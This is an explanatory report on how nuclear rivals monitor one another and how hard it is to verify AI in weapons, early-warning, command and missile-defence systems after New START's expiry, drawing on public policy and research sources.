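# Monitoring and verifying AI in rival nuclear forces

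## How nuclear rivals watch each other, and what AI changes

Nuclear-armed states continuously watch one another's forces to judge what a rival's weapons can do and what its leaders intend to do with them. They photograph missile bases from orbit, intercept radio signals from missile tests and, where a treaty allows it, send inspectors onto the other side's bases. The United States, Russia and China have the three largest arsenals. From 1972, Washington and Moscow reached a series of agreements that made much of this watching lawful and routine, the last of which expired in February 2026. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering missile and drone guidance, the networks that detect an incoming attack, and the systems through which leaders would order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

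### Why states want to know

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on this capability, because a government that expects retaliation gains little by striking first. Counterforce is the attempt to prevent retaliation by attacking the opponent's nuclear weapons, including missiles in silos, bombers on runways, and submarines in port or, if the attacker can find them, at sea. States protect their weapons by burying them, hiding them or keeping them on the move.

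A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its missiles would not survive a first strike has a reason to build more of them, keep them at higher alert and, in a crisis, fire them before it loses them. A rival that notices the higher alert may start to worry about its own missiles. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning, and that Russian and Chinese planners have the same fear about the United States today. It also argues that good verification keeps governments from planning around the worst case. Governments still limit the access they give, because information that reassures a rival can also help it target their forces.

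### Satellites, declarations and inspectors

The oldest source of knowledge is national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and listening systems a state uses without the other state's help. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union put their limits mainly on missile launchers rather than on missiles or warheads, because a silo is large and does not move, so a satellite camera can find it and an analyst can count it. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment against them.

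The arrangement was informal. According to *Technology and politics*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Soviet government at first called satellite photography a violation of international law, then dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. The negotiators never defined "national technical means" in the treaties that relied on them, because American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with Moscow and an incomplete list might have left the missing ones unprotected.

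The two governments came to rely on each other's declarations for what satellites could not show. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required them to exchange data every six months. Each side declared its total number of deployed warheads, how many were on land-based missiles and how many on submarine missiles, and the number at each base open to inspection. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other when a missile entered or left deployment. Edward Ifft, in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), puts the number of notifications at roughly 2,000 a year, nearly all of them classified.

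On-site inspections, which require the host's consent, tested those declarations. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads. The host first declared how many re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads, were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which they could do for up to ten missiles a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect sensitive details, as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were. Ten missiles is a small sample from several hundred, but a host tempted to declare falsely could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

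Collecting information in any of these ways is monitoring. Verification is judging from that information whether a state is keeping a specific agreement. Monitoring can leave verification incomplete, as it did with Russia's warheads in 2024. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits that year, but it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, because Russia was probably close to it and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's end, that suspicion came from national technical means. Remote monitoring had therefore raised a doubt about a few warheads that it could not settle. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty either, though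 it called them "uniquely valuable" for the purpose.

### What ended with New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one five-year extension its terms allowed.

Much of the treaty's monitoring and consultation had stopped years before it ended. The two sides agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused when the United States wanted to resume them in 2022. On 28 February 2023 Russia declared its participation suspended and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data update that March and its notifications from June. The joint commission where the two governments discussed compliance also stopped meeting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* recounts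 that some critics were calling the treaty a "zombie" by the end.

The remaining legal obligations ended in February. They included the caps and the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, which Ifft counts among the losses. The two governments therefore no longer have a set of obligations to return to if relations improve.

The caps mattered because both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have. The 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their arsenals could nearly double. The federation thinks this is highly unlikely and expects selective, gradual additions. Those would be hard to track from outside because a missile's nose cone hides the extra warheads.

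Very little has replaced the treaty. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old numerical limits only as long as the United States did. Axios had reported talk of a six-month informal understanding. Asked about it on 17 February, the senior State Department official Christopher Yeaw replied, "I know of no such agreement", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Any such understanding would have expired in August.

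In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) raise a more basic objection to any such handshake. Without agreed definitions, each government decides for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon. If there are no inspections, either government can also add warheads to a submarine and send it back to sea without the other knowing.

A 1988 agreement that never depended on New START committed Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any strategic ballistic missile launch. PNND, a network of parliamentarians, summarizes the terms in *Agreement Between the United States and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* recommends that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France discuss extending such notices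 to all five and keeping "humans in the loop" in nuclear command.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, for an unprecedented three-way summit and issued a joint statement. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points, the last of which includes two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed that wording in 1985, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and five nuclear powers, including these three, repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of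 Ukraine.

The declaration contains no arms-control commitments, such as limits, data sharing or inspections, and no date for the dialogue to begin. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The text does not mention AI, although Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for it. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that nuclear arms-control dialogue would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

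China is the hardest of the three to bring into an arms control agreement. It has never joined one limiting its strategic nuclear arms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile is in the low 600s and on course to reach 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has long held that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. Its disarmament ambassador said on 6 February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". In October, Beijing's envoy at the United Nations called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

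The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's own statement at Shenzhen left out the usual precondition, but one omission is weak evidence of a change. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. That sounds like the old precondition with a specific number. In an interview for *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group concluded that China had avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation it regards as unfair.

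### What "AI-enabled" means, and why counting fails

"AI-enabled" is a loose label for nuclear forces, which have used automation for decades. Cruise missiles designed in the 1970s could correct their course by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and early-warning computers have long sorted radar and satellite signals by fixed rules. Engineers wrote those rules, and another engineer with the code could, in principle, work out what the system would do.

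In machine learning, by contrast, developers give a program many examples, such as satellite images with and without missile trucks, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's answers are mostly right. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and even the developers learn what the system does largely by testing it. Language models are very large machine-learning systems trained mainly on text. A military staff could use one to summarise intelligence reports, draft plans or direct other software. A single weapon or command system may contain both old automation and new models, so one can't predict much about its behaviour from the label "AI" alone.

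A rival has good reason to care what software the other side uses, because software can shift the nuclear balance without changing the number of weapons on either side. A program that finds mobile launchers in satellite images faster than human analysts can would make counterforce strikes easier, while a better filter for false alarms in early warning would make everyone safer.

Arms control developed around silos, submarines and bombers, which take years to build and which analysts can count. Counting copies of a program is of little use, because they cost almost nothing to make. Two drones of the same model can also run different programs while looking identical, whether seen from orbit or from a metre away. An operator can even replace the program overnight, after inspectors leave.

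The nearest precedent for verifying AI is counting the warheads inside a missile. Satellites could photograph the missile but not the warheads inside it, so negotiators agreed to let inspectors count the warheads' shapes under a cover. That worked because the host could reveal the number while hiding the design. With software, the rival needs to know about the design itself, which the owner has strong reasons to keep secret.

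Russia's autonomous underwater system, one of several novel nuclear delivery vehicles, shows where this leaves an analyst. It stayed outside New START and every other arms control framework, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes, though a future treaty could cap such vehicles much as earlier ones capped missiles. For that vehicle, and for any other AI-enabled part of a nuclear force, the problem divides into three questions:

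- Can an outsider see the hardware, meaning the vehicle itself, its base and its tests?
- Can an outsider assess the software, and tell whether "autonomous" means holding a course or choosing a target?
- Can an outsider judge the purpose? Putin has said that Russia's novel systems are meant to counter American missile defences, which would make them weapons of retaliation, but an American planner has to consider whether Russia could also use them to strike first.

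## Deciding what must be known about each kind of system

Outsiders can see some parts of a nuclear force far more easily than others. A submarine needs a shipyard and a pier, whereas the rule for when a warning computer sounds an alarm may be a single number in a program.

Hidden settings of this sort existed before machine learning. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean instead. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cite reports that both sides could restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its American target. Satellites could count the silos but could not show which target a missile had in its memory. For each kind of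 system, an analyst has to work out which fears about the rival depend on settings like these.

### Delivery: Poseidon and other weapons that steer themselves

Poseidon, the autonomous underwater system that stayed outside New START, is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to cross an ocean and explode a nuclear warhead off an enemy coast or near a group of aircraft carriers. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives it a length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进* (Phoenix, 2026), a Chinese report that relays the Russian newspaper Izvestia, puts the length at about 20 metres and the speed at 60 to 70 knots. The four-metre gap suggests that few of these figures have been publicly measured.

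The programme around the torpedo is much easier to follow. According to Nilsen, the submarine Khabarovsk, the first of three designed to carry Poseidon, left its shipyard in Severodvinsk for sea trials on 17 August 2026. Neither the yard nor Russian state media announced the voyage, but Russian military bloggers reported it and a photograph appeared on social media. Khabarovsk has the hull of a ballistic-missile submarine without the missile section, so it is noticeably shorter. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons. Work on a second boat began in 2025. Russia is also building a dedicated Poseidon facility for its Pacific Fleet, which Khabarovsk will join.

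In late 2026 Poseidon was close to entering service. On 26 July Putin told sailors that work on the weapon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to Vesti's *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (2026). Experts Izvestia consulted in October expected Khabarovsk to reach the navy within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030.

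Tests are harder to interpret than shipbuilding. Satellite images from the summer of 2021 seemed to show a Poseidon test round aboard a support ship at Severodvinsk, though TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* says it may have been a stand-in of similar size. Protothema's *Russia “tried & failed” to test “doomsday” Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo* (2022) reports that American intelligence sources believed in November 2022 that Russia had tried and failed to test the weapon; the submarine had returned to base from the Arctic. On 29 October 2025, Putin announced a successful test. The public evidence that the reactor ran is his statement, quoted by Liang and Karamitsu (2025) in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, that a submarine had launched Poseidon on its booster engine and that the reactor had then propelled it "for a certain duration".

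Russia does not have to give advance notice of these tests because the 1988 notification agreement covers only ballistic missiles. The analyst Maxim Starchak thinks this raises the risk of escalation because it could keep the United States on constant alert, according to Asia Times. A new rule seems far off, since Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, expects the Kremlin to negotiate strategic limits only if it is confident of winning significant concessions.

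These sightings don't show what AI does inside Poseidon, and the Russian government has said little about it. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found one Russian article suggesting that the torpedo might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on its way to the target. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagreed, expecting simple, reliable operating modes and a fairly direct route. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target, though the software may have changed since 2019.

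In a crisis, the most important hidden property might be whether Moscow can recall a Poseidon torpedo after launch. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that at 70 knots it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York, so a war could end while it was still under way. A Russian expert told Izvestia that Poseidon can wait in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. If so, it has a receiver, but it may not be able to accept an order to cancel. One argument against including a recall link is that it would give an attacker a way to interfere.

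Poseidon's hardware gives some evidence of its purpose. The torpedo takes a day or more to arrive and cannot reach inland targets, so it is badly suited to a surprise attack on American missile silos. This supports Putin's account of it as a weapon of retaliation. First use at sea is harder to rule out. Horowitz and colleagues argue that Russian leaders might be more inclined to consider a limited nuclear strike on ships if they trusted Poseidon to get past submarine hunters and hit a carrier group. Whether that trust would be justified depends on how well the torpedo can find and follow moving ships, which is largely a matter of software.

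Aircraft raise the same problem because one airframe may fly with or without a crew. The American B-21 bomber is nuclear-capable and reportedly "optionally manned". In 2016 the general who headed the Air Force's bomber and missile command said that the plan was to fly it with a crew, and that he particularly liked having one for nuclear missions. In 2012 a Russian general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The appeal of removing the crew is endurance, since uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours and B-2 crews for at most 40. A rival that saw such an aircraft on patrol would want to know whether it flies home, circles or carries on after losing its radio link. Militaries have lost control of drones before, including an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011.

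Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons give a rival much less time to work out what they are doing. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to the edge of space, separates from it and steers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket's launch. Radar operators can then calculate roughly where an ordinary ballistic warhead will land, but a glider can turn, so the defender may not know its target until late in the flight. The glider's software may be following a route that planners loaded before launch or choosing a new one to avoid radars, and the track could look the same in both cases.

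Burevestnik, another new Russian weapon, shows how little a flight test may reveal about whether a missile can plan its own manoeuvres. It is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, slower than a glider but also designed to get around defences. Liang and Karamitsu report that Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said it flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025 and completed all its "prescribed" manoeuvres. If that word is accurate, engineers planned the turns in advance, and the flight is no evidence that the missile can plan its own. Outsiders had learned more about the hardware, and in September 2024 the imagery analyst Decker Eveleth located a possible launch site beside a warhead store at Vologda. But after the test Putin said that the armed forces still had to decide how they would use the missile, so no monitoring could yet have revealed its intended use.

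The worry about a fast glider is that Russia or China might use it to hit command posts before leaders could react, rather than to get through defences in retaliation. Whether it could do this depends largely on how precisely it can correct its aim in the last seconds. A rival can estimate that precision from test impacts if it can observe them, but it cannot tell whether the version in service uses the same guidance software as the one tested.

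### Early warning: what the computer counts as an attack

An early-warning network uses satellites and ground radars to determine whether missiles are on their way. The satellites detect the hot exhaust of a launch, and the radars later track the objects that come over the horizon. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that current systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result.

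A machine-learning classifier would sort the same signals differently. Engineers would train it on recordings of past events, each labeled, for example, as a missile launch, space launch, forest fire or reflection. It would then score how closely a new event resembled a missile launch, and the network would raise an alarm whenever the score passed a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer real launches but causes more false alarms. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse when setting the threshold, and outsiders can't observe that decision.

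False alarms matter so much because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a network examines 1,000 suspicious flashes a day and wrongly classifies one in 100,000 as an attack. It would produce a false alarm about every 100 days, and as long as nobody launched a nuclear attack, all its alarms would be false. If it made a tenth as many errors, the interval would grow to nearly three years. The alarms would still be false, but an officer who hadn't seen one in three years might be quicker to believe it.

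Missile tests and space launches supply many examples of single rockets in flight, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues stress this lack of data for the harder task of predicting an attack before it starts, where no data exist on which signs would be reliable. A machine-learning system could at best report that something was unusual. Hand-written rules are not much better, because the analysts who write them do not know the signs either. A country preparing to strike first may also look very like one preparing to launch because it fears a strike.

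Engineers can simulate a large attack, including jamming and decoys, but a classifier trained on simulations reflects its makers' guess about how the enemy will behave. Image-recognition networks are also known to be vulnerable to inputs deliberately altered to fool them. A rival would therefore like to know what the training data contained, both to judge the risk of an accident and to learn how to evade the classifier.

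The best-known false alarm involved no machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer assigned the report its highest confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he had what he later called a funny feeling in his gut and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellites had measured only flashes. A screen that displayed "flash" would have described the evidence more accurately and left the interpretation to Petrov. An American analyst could have tracked every Oko satellite without learning what that screen displayed or how far Soviet officers trusted it.

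Operators' trust in a machine can strongly affect what happens even where people make the final decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but Army investigators found a culture of trusting the automated radar without question. A rival would need to know something about the training of a warning system's operators, as well as its code, to predict what the system will do.

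Monitors would also have to know about a system's inputs. In the last years of the Cold War, the KGB used a computer model called VRYAN to estimate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted what their leaders already feared, and the model's output then strengthened those fears. A spy who stole the program would not have found this bias, because it was in the reports.

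A rival's main questions about an early-warning system are whether the other side would launch its missiles because of an alarm and how easily that alarm could go off. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman suggesting that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack. If so, China would have reason to set a low alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. Saalman's work dates from 2018, when China's arsenal was less than half its present size. A larger force that is harder to destroy should make a missed warning less dangerous, so Chinese priorities may well have shifted, but outside observers cannot see where China sets the threshold.

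### Command: Perimeter and its possible successors

The standard example of automated nuclear command is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", and people who worked in the Soviet military still disagree about how automatic it was. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it mainly from interviews with former officers. In the usual account it worked like this:

1. Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
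2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could then fire special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

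In this version a person still makes the last decision, though it is a junior officer who has just lost contact with everyone above them. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union studied such a system, and perhaps built it, but never put it into service, though they may have meant only a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that it was active but left the degree of automation unclear. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists Perimeter in its abstract among automated launch systems that a state has deployed, although the paper's description also leaves the final step to an official in a bunker. More than thirty years later, we still don't know the crucial fact, which is whether somebody could have refused to launch. During the Cold War, satellites might have photographed the digging of the bunker and radars might have tracked the rockets in tests, but neither would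 have shown whether anyone could refuse.

Perimeter's purpose was just as easy to misread. It may have been meant to give Soviet leaders more time to decide whether to launch, though it sounds reckless to an outsider. Former officers said it was meant to calm those leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain even after Moscow was destroyed. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, which makes little sense if it was meant to frighten an enemy.

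Other governments might want rivals to believe that they have automated nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible or effective, using British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different versions of a Russian threat meant to keep NATO countries from helping Estonia. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. There was also some evidence in all three groups, though inconsistent, that a threat backed by automated launch was more credible or more effective than an explicit threat that left people in charge of the launch.

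The scenario told participants that the launch system was automated, but a real government would have to convince a suspicious rival of this. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Monitoring therefore has to allow for the possibility that a state might falsely claim or deny that its system is automated.

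#### What the three governments plan now

American officers have described their plans in public. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, reports a panel at which Major General Ty Neuman said that AI has to be part of the next generation of nuclear command and control. Neuman wants AI to pick the fastest secure path between the president and the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of the many channels were safe if an enemy had compromised some of them. A Space Force colonel, Ryan Rose, suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and spot cyberattacks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, wanted to be able to offer a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a journal article on costs and benefits, also describes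 opportunities in planning and maintenance.

These officers all promised that a human would decide on any launch. But Neuman described a fairly modest role for the human on the communications side, which was to make sure "that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right".

The Pentagon is clearly moving towards using AI in its nuclear architecture, but it is less clear how far the work has gone. Mishra and Reiner note that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI, while Strategic Command asked in its 2025 statement for data scientists to help bring it into the architecture. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is well placed to know, but the claim is hard to reconcile with what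 Neuman had said six months earlier, unless "directly" excludes routing and maintenance. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) reports that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said the Pentagon had no standing guidance on the subject, as far as his organisation could tell. Outsiders therefore know the United States' ambitions but very little about the software it has installed, even though it discloses more than the other two governments.

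Faster planning is the item on the American list that would worry a rival most. Software that prepares strike options in two minutes would help a president who was under attack, but also one who wanted to hit mobile missiles before they moved. Russian and Chinese planners would want to know which kinds of option the software can produce, but they cannot tell from outside.

Public evidence about Russia and China is much thinner. Russia opened a National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014 to combine information for conventional and nuclear operations, and it has invested in AI partly to analyse the data that reach the centre. China has invested heavily in AI to support military decisions, partly so that its forces can recognise and respond to a disarming attack sooner. Both points come from Horowitz and colleagues, who drew on Chinese military writing and on Western research from 2017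 and 2018. This is good evidence of interest, but it does not identify any program in use or show what authority such a program has. American plans look more advanced partly because American generals discuss them on public panels, so the difference in evidence does not reliably show which country has automated more.

### Counter-measures: Golden Dome and decoys

Golden Dome is the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most contentious part is a fleet of space-based interceptors, satellites that would ram a missile while its engines were still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. Each satellite is usually too far from the launch site to reach a missile in time, so the fleet has to be large enough to keep some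 within reach at all times.

How many satellites that takes depends on how far each one can travel before the missile's engines stop:

*reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)*

Burn time is how long the missile's engines run. Outsiders can often work it out. Russia's Topol missile, for example, burns for 186 seconds, a figure that comes from data Russia published for a space rocket based on it. Release time is how long the defender needs to detect the launch, decide that it is a threat and assign an interceptor. It depends on sensors and software. Stein and colleagues consider release times of 45, 30 and 15 seconds, and the shortest assumes a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command.

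That half-minute greatly changes the area an interceptor can cover. Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second, the speed they consider most feasible, against a Topol launched from a single point. With a 45-second release, it has 141 seconds left and can reach 564 kilometres. With a 15-second release, it can reach 684 kilometres. The area covered grows with the square of the distance, so the faster release increases it by nearly half, and about a third fewer satellites could do the same job. Against a missile that burned for only 100 seconds, the faster release would more than double the area. A Russian analyst who counted every satellite correctly but did not know the release time could therefore still misjudge the defence badly.

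The same half-minute determines whether a person is involved. A 15-second release leaves practically no time for a human decision, and Stein and colleagues warn that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Michael Guetlein, the general in charge of Golden Dome, has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce" and resisted giving details. Analysts can sometimes work backwards from published results. Stein and colleagues inferred that a Congressional Budget Office study had made an unstated assumption of a release time of around 15 seconds. But this is only the study's assumption, and the real system may be faster or slower.

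Moscow and Beijing mainly need to know whose missiles the defence is meant to stop. A shield that could not stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, which would weaken Russia's second-strike capability. The satellites' orbits and numbers offer some evidence. Designers size a constellation partly by the northernmost latitude it has to cover, and anyone with a telescope or radar can work out a satellite's orbit. Russia's silo fields lie north of 50 degrees, while all of North Korea lies south of about 43, so a fleet that stayed over the lower latitudes would be little use against Russian silos. This would reassure Beijing less, because China's newest silo fields are at about the same latitude as North Korea. Beijing would have to judge from the size of the fleet, and therefore also from the release time, which it cannot observe.

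With decoys, the attacker is the one with something to hide. Once a missile's engines have stopped, its upper stage can release decoys along with the warheads to confuse the defender. A machine-learning system might learn to separate the two by small differences in how they cool or tumble, but it would need examples, and an attacker can keep its best decoys out of any test that a rival might watch. Early warning also lacks training data, but here the attacker is deliberately withholding it. Stein and colleagues conclude that highly effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China.

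Neither side can then be sure how well the defence would work. A cautious defender has to assume that some warheads will get through, while a cautious attacker has to plan for the software being good, and so has a reason to build more missiles, or weapons like Poseidon that go around the defence.

### When conventional and nuclear forces share a network

These four kinds of system increasingly draw on the same data. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a program at the North American air defence command that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. The Pentagon also has a strategy for connecting all its forces through shared networks and using AI to interpret the data. Integrating nuclear command and control is one of the strategy's five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead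 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Shanahan argues that systems nobody thinks of as nuclear pose the greater danger. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. For example, a vision model on a conventional drone might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher. A language model might then condense the report into a daily summary, which a planner uses in a briefing on nuclear options. Each step may look harmless, and by the end no one may remember that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because leaders may otherwise not know about it. A Russian analyst would then have little chance of finding out.

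When nuclear command takes data from conventional networks, more of the nuclear force is hidden from rivals. When nuclear command had its own sensors and lines, a rival could at least try to list them. With shared data, the rival must also account for software such as drone vision models, intelligence tools and commercial products that suppliers may update every few weeks. The hardware does not show the connection, since a radar looks the same whether its data stop at an air-defence headquarters or continue to nuclear command. Hirsh reports that experts on AI and nuclear weapons find this the most troubling development, because decisions about conventional and nuclear targets are becoming harder to keep apart.

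For all four kinds of system, an outside observer can be fairly confident about large hardware but much less confident about the software that governs its use.

| Kind of system | Visible signs | Hidden properties | Confidence an outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (Poseidon, uncrewed bombers, hypersonic gliders) | Carrier submarines, bases, airframes, many tests | Recall, lost-link behaviour, route and target selection | High on existence and rough status; low on autonomy |
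| Early warning | Radars, satellites and their orbits | Alarm threshold, training data, screen design, operators' trust | High on sensor coverage; very low on what triggers an alarm |
| Command | Some bunkers, antennas and command-rocket tests; official statements | Who can refuse an order, which options software proposes, which data it uses | Moderate on American aims; low on everything in use, especially in Russia and China |
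| Counter-measures (Golden Dome, decoys) | Number and orbits of interceptors, missile burn times | Release time, human approval, ability to tell warheads from decoys | High on numbers once deployed; low on performance |

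## Finding and tracking weapons from a distance

Outsiders know a nuclear force's large hardware better than its other parts, but they have to find it first. China covers nearly ten million square kilometres, and a mobile missile launcher is about the size of an articulated lorry. For decades the main limit on the search was the number of people available to look at photographs. Software has eased that limit for weapons that stay in one place but has helped less with those that move.

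### How a machine search works

Satellites and listening stations first collect images and signals over a wide area. Software then flags the few places that resemble the target, and people discard the obvious mistakes. Analysts use another sensor, such as a radar satellite or a sharper camera, to confirm what is at the remaining sites.

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues reported a university experiment that used a computer to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence sites. These sites are not nuclear, but they are easy for a computer to recognise from above because most have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post.

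The researchers trained an image-recognition network on only 94 pictures of such sites from elsewhere in China. They shifted, flipped and rotated each picture to make thousands of variants, and used pictures of places five kilometres from each site as examples of what to ignore. A network they trained on about 2,200 sites worldwide did slightly worse in testing, probably because Chinese sites look more like one another than like Syrian or Russian ones.

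The network examined about 19.6 million overlapping image tiles and flagged about 9,300 of them. Several flags often fell on the same spot, so a second program grouped neighbouring flags into about 2,100 candidate sites, which together covered 0.15% of the area. Four people who had never analysed satellite images reviewed the candidates in 42 minutes on average. Three students with several hundred hours of experience had taken about 60 hours to search the region by eye. Both groups scored about 90% on F1, a measure that penalises missed sites as well as false ones.

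The 42 minutes exclude computer time, which was most of a day of training followed by about 13 hours of processing. This extra time matters little for a large government, which can buy more processors far more easily than it can train more analysts.

The area held 16 real sites. The network flagged one of them with 99.999% confidence, but the grouping program discarded any flag that had no neighbours, so the reviewers never saw it. One of the novices missed four more sites that did appear on the screen. The network did flag a site facing Taiwan, even though its pads were in a semicircle, unlike those at any of the 100 or so other Chinese sites in the collection.

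The search produced a list of sites. The launchers drive from one to another, so Marcum and colleagues often could not tell from a single picture whether a site was in use.

Newer systems can detect traces of activity as well as shapes. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how analysts now use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from many radar echoes as the satellite moves along its orbit. It works at night and through cloud. If the satellite repeats its path, software can compare the two passes and mark ground that has shifted very slightly between them. The comparison can show that somebody has dug up a road into a base or driven heavy vehicles along it since the last pass, where an ordinary photograph might show only the road. Korda thinks the method could help to verify future arms control agreements.

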